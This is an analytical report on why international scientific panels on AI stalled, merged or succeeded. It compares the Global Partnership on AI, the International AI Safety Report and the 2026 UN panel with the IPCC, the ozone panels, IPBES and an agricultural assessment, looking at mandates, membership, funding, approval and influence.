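# Why international scientific panels on AI stalled, merged or succeeded

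## What a scientific panel is and how to judge one

An international scientific panel on artificial intelligence (AI) is a group of experts who review the research and tell many governments at once what it shows and how certain it is. Governments have tried to set up such a body several times since 2018, when Canada and France proposed an International Panel on AI. This became the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which in 2024 joined the AI work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. In 2023 the British government commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, and the UN Secretary-General convened a temporary advisory body. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed 40 experts to a standing panel. The usual model for an AI panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded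 in 1988. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries before publication.

### Assessments and the bodies that write them

These panels write scientific assessments, which are reviews, written for decision-makers, of what existing research shows and how certain it is. Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, use a slightly wider definition that includes any formal effort to assemble selected knowledge and publish it in a form meant to help with decisions. "Formal" here only means that an outsider can easily tell who took part, what they produced and who issued it. Publication separates an assessment from a memo that a science adviser writes for one minister.

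Clark and colleagues also count assessments that include new research, but the UN panel does no new research. Governments asked it to synthesise and analyse existing research in the resolution that created it, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), so it depends on what other people have chosen to study and publish. Industry funds much AI research, and its money favours commercial applications over work on social effects, according to Tony Oweke's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke earlier negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. The panel can point out that work on social effects is lacking, but it cannot do that work itself.

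Other kinds of body work on the same problems as scientific panels but do different jobs. Suppose each were asked whether schools should let twelve-year-olds do homework with a chatbot. A scientific panel would report what studies of learning have found, how good those studies are, and what nobody has studied. An advisory body would also recommend something, perhaps an age limit. A partnership would find willing schools and run a pilot. A regulator would set the age limit and fine companies that ignored it.

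The United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel draws one of these distinctions between the UN's own two bodies. It describes the earlier advisory body as a temporary, policy-oriented group that advised the Secretary-General, and the panel as a standing body that produces annual assessments and will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy. The Global Partnership is a partnership in the sense above. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, ministers sit at the top, more than 500 experts contribute, and centres in Paris, Montreal and Tokyo help to test and pilot projects. But it also publishes reports, and it began as a proposal for a panel. The Safety Report is unusual because it is a publication with a chair, a writing team and some support staff, but no organisation around it. It is still an assessment in the strict sense and, like the other three, is not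 a regulator.

| Body | Proposed and created | Sponsor | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Partnership on AI | Canada and France proposed a panel in 2018; the partnership launched in June 2020 | Fourteen countries and the EU at the start; now the OECD and member governments | Joined the OECD's AI work in July 2024; 46 countries and the EU belong |
| International AI Safety Report | The UK announced it in November 2023; interim edition May 2024, first full edition January 2025 | UK government | Second edition came out in February 2026 |
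| UN advisory body | Convened in 2023 | UN Secretary-General | Finished in 2024 with its final report |
| UN panel | Governments agreed on it in September 2024 and created it in August 2025; members appointed February 2026 | UN General Assembly | First report July 2026, first short brief September 2026 |

"Created" refers to different kinds of events in that table. The OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026) gives 15 June 2020 as the date the Global Partnership was created. The UN panel formally existed for almost six months before it had members, whose three-year term began on 12 February 2026, according to Minkara's account for the UN's Washington office. The UK announced the Safety Report at the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, to chair it, according to the UK government's *International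 AI Safety Report* notice.

### Four design choices

Whoever sets up a body like this has to settle its mandate, its membership, its funding and its independence from governments.

The mandate is the written task that the founders give a body, including what it may not do. Mandates differ most sharply on whether the body may recommend policies or only describe evidence. The UN advisory body was allowed to recommend policies, and did. The General Assembly asked the UN panel for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures* likewise ruled out policy recommendations in the Safety Report. Mandates also exclude subjects. The UN panel may not cover military AI. The Safety Report covers only general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues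 (2026) narrowed the second edition further, to risks that arise at the frontier of what such models can do. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, all covered in the 2025 edition, partly so that the report would complement the UN panel.

Governments can name a panel's experts, or a chair can choose them. Under the merger plan of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI, 2024), member countries nominate experts, though staff may invite others for balance. The Safety Report is closer to the second approach. Its writers work under the chair and have full discretion over the content, while nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations give only technical feedback. The UN mixed the two methods. An open call drew over 2,600 applications, the Secretary-General recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them, with no more than two of any nationality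 or affiliation.

The 40 members serve in a personal capacity, which means they speak for themselves and take no instructions from a government or an employer. This status doesn't change who pays them. Oweke notes that four of the 40 have their main job at a large American technology company. To address such conflicts of interest, the Assembly required every member to disclose them, on appointment and afterwards.

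A panel can be funded by regular dues or by gifts. Since the merger, the Global Partnership's secretariat, the permanent staff who organise its work, has been funded mainly from the OECD's core budget. Countries that do not already pay into that budget owe €20,000 a year, down from €54,000 before the merger. The UN panel has no such income. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to find staff support "within existing resources" and encouraged states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions publicly. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) relies on the UK government, which undertook in its announcement of the report to provide the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home.

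A panel's independence from governments depends largely on who approves the final text. In the Global Partnership, that is the plenary, where all member governments meet to make formal decisions. Under the merger plan, the secretariat takes an outline to the plenary, writes the full document with the experts' advice, and then brings it back for approval. The plenary decides by consensus, so one objecting government can delay a paper. The chair makes the final decision on the Safety Report. The UN panel's findings don't need UN approval, and its secretariat may not direct the scientific work. Governments receive the panel's finished reports at the Global Dialogue, a yearly UN meeting on AI governance.

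### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

Judging a panel takes more than assessing the quality of its science. Around the turn of the century, a group of researchers, many of them at Harvard, tried to explain why some environmental assessments changed policy and others did not. They arrived at three tests, which *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) defines as follows.

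Credibility is whether users think the information meets scientific standards. Few ministers can check that themselves, so they rely on proxies such as who took part, how the work proceeded, and whether the organisation has been right before. Relevance (the researchers call it salience) is whether the information bears on a choice the user faces, in time to help. A farmer, for example, wants to know when the rain will come as well as how much. Legitimacy is whether users see the process as fair and attentive to their concerns. In the IPCC's early years, participants from developing countries questioned how few of their scientists were involved. That complaint was about legitimacy, and it would stand even if every number in the reports were right.

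Users judge all three, so the same report may pass in one country and fail in another. A bad failure on any one of them can make an assessment ineffective. *From science to policy* (Cash and Clark, 2001) describes the standard example, the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which ran to over 1,000 pages and drew on more than 1,500 scientists. The UN's environment programme presented it in November 1995 to the governments that had joined the biodiversity convention. Those governments had little interest in the questions the scientists had asked, and they largely ignored it.

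Improving a panel on one test can make it do worse on another. Suppose a panel reviews AI tools for reading chest X-rays. Its first report is careful, but health ministries find it useless because every study in it comes from large hospitals in rich countries. The chair then invites thirty ministries to help set the questions and comment on drafts. The second report covers rural clinics that have no radiologist, and the ministries find it relevant. Countries that had felt left out also think the process is fairer. But two of the ministries have just bought one of these tools, and the final chapter on error rates is milder than the draft. There may be an innocent reason, such as a late study with better results, but readers who know the ministries were involved can't tell, so they trust the whole report a little less. If the chair excludes the ministries again, trust recovers, but the next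 report becomes less relevant to them.

A gain on one judgement does not always mean a loss on another. If one of those ministries had handed over its clinics' own test data, the second report would have gained credibility too. Cash and colleagues describe similar cases, such as one in the Pacific islands where local managers' data made forecasts more believable to the people who used them. They could not offer a formula for balancing the three judgements. But *Information as Influence*, by Clark, Mitchell and colleagues, connects the judgements to rules that an organiser controls on who takes part, how to frame the problem and what to cover, which is why the design choices above are worth following.

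The framework rests on case studies, and Clark and colleagues describe their aim as exploring propositions rather than testing them. Oliver and Pearce, in *Under what conditions is science considered relevant and authoritative in policymaking?*, treat the three perceptions as determining whether anyone uses the evidence. The original claim was weaker, that reaching a threshold on all three seemed necessary for influence but not sufficient. The cases also come from water, climate, farming and fisheries, which change less between editions of a report than AI does. The tests are best treated as good questions to ask about a panel but poor predictors of what will happen to it.

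### Stalled, merged, succeeded

These words are easy to use loosely, so each needs a meaning that someone could check against documents.

A body has stalled when a report its own plans call for, or a decision it needs to continue, is more than six months late, or when its members give up on that report or decision. Six months is arbitrary, but without some allowance every late report would count. The Global Partnership stalled by this definition in 2023. The agreement under which the OECD hosted its secretariat was due to end that December, and members tried but failed to negotiate a new one.

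A body has merged when another organisation takes over its staff, budget or decisions, even if its name survives. The combined body that OECD (2024) announced at a summit in New Delhi in July 2024 had 44 countries and kept the Global Partnership's name. Merging is different from failing. In February 2026 the combined partnership's ministers called the merger a success and welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia as members, according to GPAI (2026). The ministers' praise for their own arrangement is weak evidence of success, but the two new members are some evidence.

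A body has succeeded if it has delivered what its mandate requires without stalling, and at least one government or international organisation has used its work to make a decision. A body with a recurring task must have delivered at least two rounds. By this standard it is too early to call the UN panel a success, however good its first year, because only one annual report has come due.

The first check is whether a panel publishes its reports on time. Under the British rules, one version of the Safety Report was due in the second quarter of 2024 and another in the fourth. The first appeared on time in May 2024, and the second was four weeks late, on 29 January 2025. The UN panel had to have a report ready for the first Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026. It released a preliminary report on 1 July, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*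 (2026). The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) records that a brief on a single incident followed on 21 September.

Influence is much harder to judge. Clark and colleagues first defined it as getting governments to adopt policies they would not otherwise have adopted, but found that this definition missed most of the influence assessments had. Assessments often worked slowly and indirectly. They changed who cared about a problem, how those people described it and what they thought was at stake, and any law came years later. Budgets, technology and public opinion were changing at the same time. The researchers also concluded that much of the effect came from the meetings and arguments around a report, which leave few written traces. Citations are weak evidence either way, since a minister can quote a report to justify a decision already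 made, and an official can rely on one without mentioning it.

A panel's influence is even harder to trace when its mandate forbids recommendations. The UN advisory body recommended a scientific panel in 2024, and the General Assembly created one in 2025, which is about as clear as evidence of influence gets. Even so, Canada and France had wanted a panel six years earlier, and some governments might have supported one without the advice. The Safety Report and the UN panel provide no such evidence, because they propose nothing that a government could adopt.

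The panels also overlap, and Bengio both chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. In February 2026 the Safety Report described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed to harm if they wait for proof. In July the UN panel similarly warned that governments waiting for clear evidence may get it only after the chance to act has passed. If a minister makes that argument next year, it will be very hard to tell which report it came from, if either.

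## The climate, ozone and biodiversity panels that came first

The IPCC, which Canada and France set out to copy in 2018, now has 195 member governments. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme founded it in 1988. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) dates its six assessments to 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2014 and 2023. The gap between assessments has grown from five years to nine. Hundreds of scientists write them without pay.

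### One IPCC cycle

The seventh cycle began in July 2023, when the plenary elected Jim Skea, a British energy researcher, as chair. It also elected the rest of the Bureau, a group of climate experts from every region who lead the work. Of the three working groups, one covers the physics of the climate, another impacts and adaptation, and the third mitigation, which means cutting emissions.

Governments then decide what each report will cover. Scientists draft an outline at a scoping meeting, and the plenary can change it before approving it. Some governments have used this stage to keep certain words out, and oil producers have opposed references to "fossil fuel". The plenary approved the three outlines for the current cycle in Hangzhou, China, in February 2025, nineteen months after Skea's election.

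Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, and the working groups' leaders choose among them, seeking a spread of expertise and regions. The leaders finished the selection in August 2025, and the three reports' authors met for the first time in Paris that December. Governments can't instruct the authors, but they do watch the selection. At the plenary in Bangkok in March 2026, Russia complained that the selection had been unfair to its government.

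Drafts go through three rounds of comment. Experts read the first draft, experts and governments read the second, and only governments comment on the last. The process is slow. In the sixth cycle, the physics report alone received more than 78,000 comments, and the authors had to answer every one.

In the last step, line-by-line approval, delegates and lead authors meet, often for a week or more, to go through the summary for policymakers. If a delegate objects to a sentence, the authors offer other wording or a smaller group works out a proposal separately. A sentence passes only when no government objects. The authors also have leverage, because the summary has to stay consistent with the underlying chapters. A government can get a finding softened or cut, but it can't insert one that the chapters don't support.

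According to an IPCC (2024) factsheet, governments "accept" the chapters and a longer Technical Summary, which means they agree that the text is comprehensive, objective and balanced, without debating it line by line. Later changes may only correct the language or bring the chapters into line with the approved summary, so an edit that diplomats win in the plenary can also change the chapters. After the three reports are done, a smaller team writes a synthesis of them, and the plenary approves its summary line by line as well.

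### What approval did to the 2014 summary

In the best-known case, governments met in Berlin in April 2014 to approve the mitigation report's summary. The draft had charts of emissions by the World Bank's country income groups (low, lower-middle, upper-middle and high), which economists routinely use. The charts showed that most of the recent growth in emissions came from the upper-middle group, whose largest member was China.

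Several governments in that group objected. The UN climate convention of 1992 divides countries differently, placing heavier duties on a fixed list of developed countries. Governments were due to negotiate a new agreement in Paris the next year, and an IPCC chart that split developing countries by income could have been used to argue that the better-off ones should do more. The plenary works by consensus, so it removed the charts from the summary. They stayed in the Technical Summary and in the chapters, which run to more than 1,400 pages.

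Ministers, who mostly read only the summary, lost true and useful information because it was awkward for some of them, though nobody added anything false. The objectors did have a point, because any way of grouping countries favours somebody. Rich countries might well have objected instead to a chart of emissions per person since 1850.

Despite that loss, approval makes it hard for a government to dismiss a text that its own delegate passed, at least until the government changes. In 2021 every government in the room, including the big oil exporters, agreed to a sentence saying it is "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the planet. No group of scientists could have got that agreement by publishing on their own.

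Governments also tend to extend the approval process to other documents. In Bangkok, the physics group attached the proceedings of a workshop on climate tipping points to a routine progress report, which governments had not been asked to approve. Saudi Arabia, supported by India, wanted the proceedings deleted, arguing that annexing them would require line-by-line approval. The IPCC's lawyer explained that progress reports don't carry the panel's endorsement. Saudi Arabia still refused to take note of the report, and Skea moved on without a decision.

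### Who pays for it

The IPCC is funded by voluntary contributions. The IPCC (2025) budget paper for that year's plenary in Lima proposed spending 12.1 million Swiss francs in 2026, with about 40% for meetings of authors and experts and about a quarter for the secretariat. Much of the meeting money buys plane tickets for people from developing countries and former communist economies, at a standard 4,000 francs a journey. WMO and the UN Environment Programme pay the two most senior staff. Governments also help in kind, with countries such as France, China and Singapore hosting the small offices that support each working group.

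The United States had given 53.4 million francs by June 2025, 30% of all general contributions since 1989. Saudi Arabia had given 16,500 francs in total, and nothing since 2009. Because decisions are made by consensus, Saudi Arabia's low contributions do not reduce its say in them.

The panel has lost its largest donor before. The United States gave almost 2 million francs in 2016 and nothing in 2017, the first year of Donald Trump's first term. France then pledged 4.7 million francs over four years, and Norway and Denmark each promised more than a million. The 2018 accounts, which include several years of pledges, show the highest income in the panel's history.

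### The ozone panels

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, requires governments to review their controls at least every four years. Before each review, governments convene panels of experts, which must report by a deadline. There are now three panels, covering the science of the ozone layer, the effects of its loss, and technology and economics. Governments send them questions through the treaty's meetings, and the panels publish their answers without line-by-line government approval.

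The technology panel is unusual because many of its members are engineers from the companies that make or use the chemicals. Its committees cover areas such as refrigeration, foams and fire-fighting gases. Members' employers or governments mostly pay for their time, and the treaty's fund pays for travel by members from developing countries.

A committee of academics would have struggled to learn what these people knew. Electronics firms used a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) to clean circuit boards. Some of their engineers found that a different solder made the cleaning unnecessary, and they told their competitors. In 1991 the technology panel reported that industry could stop using nearly all CFCs by around the middle of the decade. The next year governments moved rich countries' deadline for phasing out CFCs from 2000 to 1996, and their deadline for halons, the fire-fighting gases, to 1994.

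The ozone panel's effect on policy was about as visible as a scientific panel's gets, but conditions were favorable. Only a few companies made CFCs, and some had substitutes to sell, so a ban could help them. Governments found it much harder to agree on methyl bromide, a gas farmers use to kill soil pests, because growers and producers had less to gain. Even so, governments have now phased out about 99% of the chemicals controlled by the Montreal Protocol.

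### Biodiversity and agriculture

Biodiversity got its standing panel much later, in 2012, when governments set up the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES). They had ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment of 1995. The design of IPBES addresses the complaint that scientists had picked the questions themselves. Member governments choose the subjects in a plenary, and governments nominate most of the experts. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–9 February 2026* (2026) lists four jobs for IPBES: assessments, tools for policymakers, training and outreach.

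The approval rule comes from the IPCC. According to the IPBES guide for its authors, the plenary approves the summary line by line and only accepts the chapters. But an IPBES assessment takes about three years, compared with six or seven for an IPCC cycle, according to Oweke's Council on Foreign Relations article. IPBES assesses one theme at a time, such as pollinators or invasive species, which keeps each job smaller. Its 2019 global assessment warned that around a million species face extinction. Governments cited that report in the background section of the biodiversity targets they agreed in Montreal in 2022. The report was better received than the 1995 assessment, probably in part because of who set the questions, though there may be other causes too.

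A wider range of groups governed the International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development than any of these panels. The World Bank and several UN agencies sponsored it, and Robert Watson, a former chair of the IPCC, directed it, with about 400 authors. Governments held half the seats on its governing bureau, and companies, farmers' groups, consumer bodies and campaigners held the other half, so that everyone with a stake in farming would treat the result as their own.

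Syngenta and other biotechnology companies withdrew from the International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development a few months before it ended, complaining that the drafts were unfair to genetically modified crops. At the final meeting in Johannesburg in April 2008, 58 governments approved the summary, but the United States, Canada and Australia would not endorse it in full because they had reservations about passages on biotechnology and trade. The assessment had no permanent staff, no treaty body had asked for it, and nobody commissioned a second one.

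Company participation worked for ozone but failed for agriculture. The ozone engineers answered narrow technical questions after governments had already decided to get rid of the chemicals. The agricultural assessment was about what kind of farming the world should have, and a seat on the bureau gave its members no reason to agree.

| Body | Mandate | Members | Money | Approval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
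| IPCC (1988) | Assess climate research without prescribing policy | Governments and observers nominate, working-group leaders choose | Voluntary gifts, mostly from governments | Governments approve the summary line by line | Six assessments, now a deadlock over the seventh |
| Ozone panels (from 1989) | Answer treaty members' questions | Scientists and many industry engineers | Employers and governments, with a treaty fund for some travel | The panels sign off their own reports | Governments tightened controls soon after key reports |
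| IPBES (2012) | Assess themes that governments choose | Governments nominate most experts | Voluntary gifts | Governments approve the summary line by line | Global assessment cited in the 2022 targets |
| Agricultural assessment (finished 2008) | One broad review of farming and knowledge | Authors under a bureau shared with companies and campaigners | World Bank, UN agencies and some governments | Governments approve the summary | Three governments withheld full endorsement, no second edition |

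### Their condition in 2026

The IPCC is in the worst trouble of its history because governments have not agreed on when to publish its next reports. Under the Paris Agreement, governments assess their collective progress every five years, and the next of these "global stocktakes" ends at a climate summit in late 2028. Some governments want all three working-group reports out in time for it, while others want one or more of them later. The plenary failed to agree in Istanbul in January 2024, and again in Sofia, Hangzhou, Lima, Bangkok and, in October 2026, Addis Ababa.

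The *Q&A* (2026) on the Addis Ababa meeting by Carbon Brief, a climate news site, names India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia as the most vocal supporters of a later date. They mainly argue that small ministries in poor countries need time to review thousands of pages, and that hurrying shuts them out. India adds that rushing now would not fix the problem, because the next cycle could not finish before the 2033 stocktake anyway. Most European governments and many small island states oppose the delay. A Pacific envoy called it a "travesty", and the Netherlands said in Bangkok that reports published after the stocktake would matter much less to policy.

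Legitimacy and relevance conflict here. The fairness argument may be cover for some oil exporters, but Tanzania and Zimbabwe also asked for more time. Nepal and Bangladesh, which are also poor, worried about further delay.

Delegates in Addis Ababa cut the proposed schedules to four, according to *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026). Two would finish all three reports by September or October 2028, and the other two would run into February or July 2029. The stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028, so even on the fastest schedule only the physics report would come out before it ends. The other two reports would reach the politicians but miss the technical phase, so a faster schedule would achieve less than the dispute suggests.

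The dispute has already affected the budget. In Bangkok, Saudi Arabia warned that putting off the timetable could leave the panel without a budget, and in October governments failed to agree one for 2027. Without an approved budget, the secretariat is not allowed to spend even the money it has. Governments met again online and agreed a partial budget for 2027 early on 4 December. Skea described it as a "severe compromise", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on that meeting. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physics group, called the IPCC's cheerful announcement "misleading". Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) quotes him as saying that the work could go on "but under very difficult conditions".

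More than 30 African countries had written before the online meeting about unreliable power and internet connections, and a negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten managed to take part. The decision on the timetable now has to wait for a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. It is almost three years late, which counts as stalling by any reasonable standard, even though the authors are still writing.

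Even without the quarrel, the panel would be short of money. It spent more than it received in both 2024 and 2025, and the secretariat told governments in March 2026 that its cash would run out by the end of 2028, just when the reports are due. South Korea offered to double its contribution and Sweden to raise its own by 150%. Based on what each paid in the first half of 2025, that comes to about 250,000 francs a year, compared with the 1.4 million the United States gave in 2024.

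The United States has left the IPCC in practice, though its departure is hard to date. In February 2025 the Trump administration kept its delegation from the panel's Hangzhou meeting. It also stopped paying and nominated no authors, according to E&E News' *The IPCC said humans cause climate change*. On 7 January 2026 Trump signed a memorandum ordering withdrawal from 66 organisations, including the IPCC and IPBES, "as soon as possible". The memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), gives no withdrawal date for either panel. It defines withdrawal from UN entities as ceasing to take part or to pay, to the extent the law permits, but it lists both panels as non-UN organisations, so that definition doesn't strictly apply to them.

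The legal question hardly matters for the IPCC, because its members are the governments that belong to the UN or WMO. The IPCC replied the next day that they are free to take part "with or without a formal announcement", so a later administration could send a delegation to the next plenary. A country can end its IPBES membership, however. In January the United States had not yet formally notified IPBES, which expected the membership to end soon, the Mail & Guardian reported.

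Some American scientists still take part. Katherine Calvin, the federal scientist whom the administration kept from going to Hangzhou, was still co-chairing the mitigation group in March 2026 and presented its progress report in Bangkok. She kept the post because the plenary elected her for the whole cycle. But without an American delegation present, nobody can commit the United States to the summary, and getting governments to commit is the main reason for accepting line-by-line approval.

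Governments still create panels on this model. On 20 June 2025, in Punta del Este, Uruguay, they created the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel on Chemicals, Waste and Pollution. Its job is to assess research, scan for new hazards and help countries build expertise. A plenary of member governments oversees it, and voluntary contributions fund it. Governments had planned to finish negotiating it by the end of 2024, and it has yet to produce an assessment. Two months after creating it, many of the same governments created the UN panel on AI without a plenary.

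### Where AI differs

AI changes too quickly for the IPCC's schedule. If governments had set up an AI panel in July 2023 and run it on the IPCC's current calendar, it would have had an outline in February 2025 and authors that August, and it would publish in 2028 at the earliest. Much of the outline would describe systems that nobody uses any more. The IPCC's shorter special reports are also slow. Governments asked for the one on 1.5°C of warming in December 2015 and approved it in October 2018.

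The UN panel's yearly reports and shorter briefs avoid that delay, but Oweke points out that the briefs get less scientific scrutiny. He also defends the long cycles of the IPCC and IPBES because they leave time for extensive review of drafts. An AI panel has to make time for that review in some other way or accept less of it.

Climate science also differs from AI research in that it relies largely on public data, from weather stations, satellites and ocean buoys that governments pay for. AI companies know how their models were trained, how people use them and what internal tests found, and they mostly decide what outsiders can see. Ozone is a closer comparison, because firms held the knowledge about substitutes and the treaty's members gained access to it by appointing the firms' engineers. But those firms already faced a phase-out date, so helping the panel let them shape a rule that was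 coming anyway and perhaps sell a substitute. AI companies face no such date. The UN panel's four members from technology companies serve in a personal capacity and can't promise their employers' data.

Governments also have no worldwide AI treaty with decisions that depend on a panel's findings. Members of the Montreal Protocol were legally required to consult its panels before adjusting controls. IPCC reports inform the global stocktake, and IPBES reports inform decisions under the biodiversity convention. The Global Dialogue has no controls to tighten or relax in response to the UN panel's reports. The UN panel therefore lacks the main way in which older panels became relevant, but governments also lose a motive to obstruct it. Governments are fighting over the IPCC's timetable because the stocktake makes the publication date matter. A government that dislikes an AI report has much less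 reason to delay it, because it can ignore the report.

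## 2018 to 2020: the proposed International Panel on AI becomes the Global Partnership

Canada held the G7 presidency in 2018 and made AI one of its themes. On 7 June, just before the summit, Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron announced that they wanted an international group of experts on AI. In the *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (Government of Canada, 2018), ministers from the two countries called it an "international study group". It would include government experts and people from science, industry and civil society, and it "must be able to work independently". It would analyse the "scientific, technical and socioeconomic information" needed to understand AI and its consequences. The IPCC's governing principles describe the IPCC's task in almost the same words.

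The proposal was closest to a scientific panel in June, but even then the ministers also wanted the group to share best practices and help countries coordinate. They left the details to a task force, which had until the end of the year to report.

### The December 2018 mandate

Trudeau announced the panel's mandate on 6 December 2018, at a G7 conference on AI in Montreal. The text, about a page long on the Prime Minister of Canada's website, gives the panel four jobs. The panel would "produce reports and assessments, at the request of its members", do analysis to "guide AI policy development", and share information through working groups. It would also follow what the G7, the G20, the OECD and the UN were doing on AI, look for gaps and "maximise coordination". The text omits the June promise that the experts could work independently.

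The IPCC writes reports that its members ask for, but it also reviews the whole field in every cycle. The AI panel had no such duty, because its mandate made comprehensive coverage an aim without setting a schedule for it. Even if police in every member country had been trying out facial recognition, the mandate would not have required a report on how often it picked out the wrong person unless a government wanted one.

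The IPCC does not give policy guidance, though it comes close with its methods for counting national emissions. Its role also doesn't include sharing information or coordinating, at least in the sense that Canada and France had in mind. Governments compare their climate policies through the UN climate convention, and nobody has asked the IPCC to find gaps or overlaps in the work of other organisations.

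There was a case for giving one body all these functions, because without an AI treaty to feed into, a body that only wrote reports would have had nobody in particular to send them to. But readers can more easily accuse a panel that also advises on policy of bending its science to suit the advice. The broad mandate also let each government join for the part it liked and assume the rest was unimportant.

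Malik Ghallab, a French roboticist who helped plan the new body, said in an October 2019 interview that the IPCC had inspired it but that it would work differently (CNRS Le Journal, *Un forum mondial pour une intelligence artificielle responsable*). He expected it to have a council of governments, a steering committee of experts and officials, and a secretariat that relied on an organisation such as the OECD.

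### What Canada and France wanted

Canada wanted to turn an early lead in AI research into jobs and influence. Its government had already launched a C$125 million strategy to attract and train researchers, and the country had more than 800 AI start-ups, according to Science|Business' *France and Canada move forward with plans for global AI expert council* (2019). In the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community* (2019), innovation minister Navdeep Bains presented the panel as a way to make AI reflect Canadian values and to spread its benefits. Domestic politics probably also encouraged the government to back the panel. On 6 September 2019, about six weeks before a federal election, the federal and Quebec governments announced a centre of expertise in Montreal to support the new body. The federal government promised C$10 million over five years and Quebec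 another C$5 million, according to Byrd (2020), in *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report*.

France was more interested in rules. In November 2018 Macron opened a UN forum on internet governance in Paris by contrasting a "Californian" internet, run by companies that nobody elected, with a Chinese one under state control. *IGF 2018 Speech by French President Emmanuel Macron* (Macron, 2018) proposed a path between them, in which governments, companies and civil society would regulate together. The speech was about the internet in general, but he made much the same case for the AI body a year later, saying it was "impossible to leave the floor to private players" or to governments with different values. France also had a financial stake, having committed €1.5 billion of public funds to AI for 2018 to 2022. Inria, the state computer-science institute, would run a Paris centre to match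 the one in Montreal.

According to *A new institution for governing AI* (2024), a retrospective from the Washington think tank Brookings, both governments had also really wanted an independent institution under their own leadership, as a check on the free-market American approach. The plan for a centre in each country fits that account.

### The United States stays out

France took over the G7 presidency in 2019, and the group's digital ministers met in Paris on 15 May. Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the EU expressed interest in the panel, as did India and New Zealand, which attended as guests. The G7's *Chair's Summary* lists all the interested parties. The United States is the only G7 member that neither proposed the panel nor appears on that list.

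The next day Bains and Cédric O, France's digital minister, published two drafts. One, the Government of Canada's *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), listed ten values that participants would commit to in their own use of AI, from human rights and transparency to closing the digital divide between rich and poor countries. The other, the Government of Canada's *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), laid out a plan for the organisation, with a yearly high-level meeting, a steering committee, a plenary of experts and an "independent Secretariat". The French government's otherwise almost identical *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* omits the word "independent". The two texts don't show whether this was a slip or a disagreement.

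Washington was probably more worried that, under the plan, participating countries would "commit to consider and advance" the panel's conclusions. IPCC members promise less, because they can approve a summary and then do nothing about it.

Michael Kratsios, the US chief technology officer, explained the objection only in May 2020, after his government had dropped it. In Fox News' *US technology chief warns China twisting AI to target critics*, he said the administration had found the project "overly focused on regulation", with too little attention to research and commercialisation. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with the drafts, which propose no regulation and include innovation, growth and the free market among their ten values. But the panel was going to report on governance and law. If it had concluded that facial recognition needed tighter rules, a government that had promised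 to "advance" its conclusions would have been in an awkward position, and many of the companies affected would have been American.

Canada and France had planned to launch the panel at the G7 summit in Biarritz that August. But on 26 August the leaders, including Donald Trump, agreed only to "acknowledge" it, along with "other related initiatives". The G7's *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation* (2019) already uses the panel's new name, the Global Partnership on AI. The leaders also welcomed the OECD's willingness to support their work on AI.

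At the end of October some 450 people from 24 countries came to a forum in Paris, where Macron announced that the Partnership would have a secretariat at the OECD as well as its two centres. Not everyone who had shown interest in May was still committed. Koichi Akaishi, a Japanese vice minister, told Science|Business that his government was "not yet" part of the talks because the idea was "not so clear for us at the moment". He suggested that UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, might be useful instead, since it had members all over the world. Of the G7 governments, only the United States refused outright.

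### Why the United States joined

The United States took over the G7 presidency in 2020. On 28 May, Kratsios and a White House colleague led an online meeting of G7 technology ministers, where all seven countries agreed to launch the Partnership (Global Government Forum, *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership*, 2020).

Kratsios gave China as the reason. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), the opening of an article he had published in the Wall Street Journal the day before, accuses the Chinese Communist Party of using AI to find and punish critics of its response to the pandemic. He told Fox News that China "will not be able to join" because it did not meet the group's principles. But the French Foreign Ministry's *Summary of the 2019 Annual Report* describes the Partnership as "open to all countries". Canada and France had included democracy and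 the rule of law among their ten values in 2019, so China would have had trouble joining their version too, but they had not presented the panel as a way to exclude China.

Kratsios also complained that Chinese companies were trying to shape UN standards on facial recognition and surveillance. But his other main point was that the Americans had worked hard to make clear that the Partnership "would not be a standard-setting or policymaking body". It could therefore do little about Chinese influence on standards beyond showing that a group of democracies agreed on some principles.

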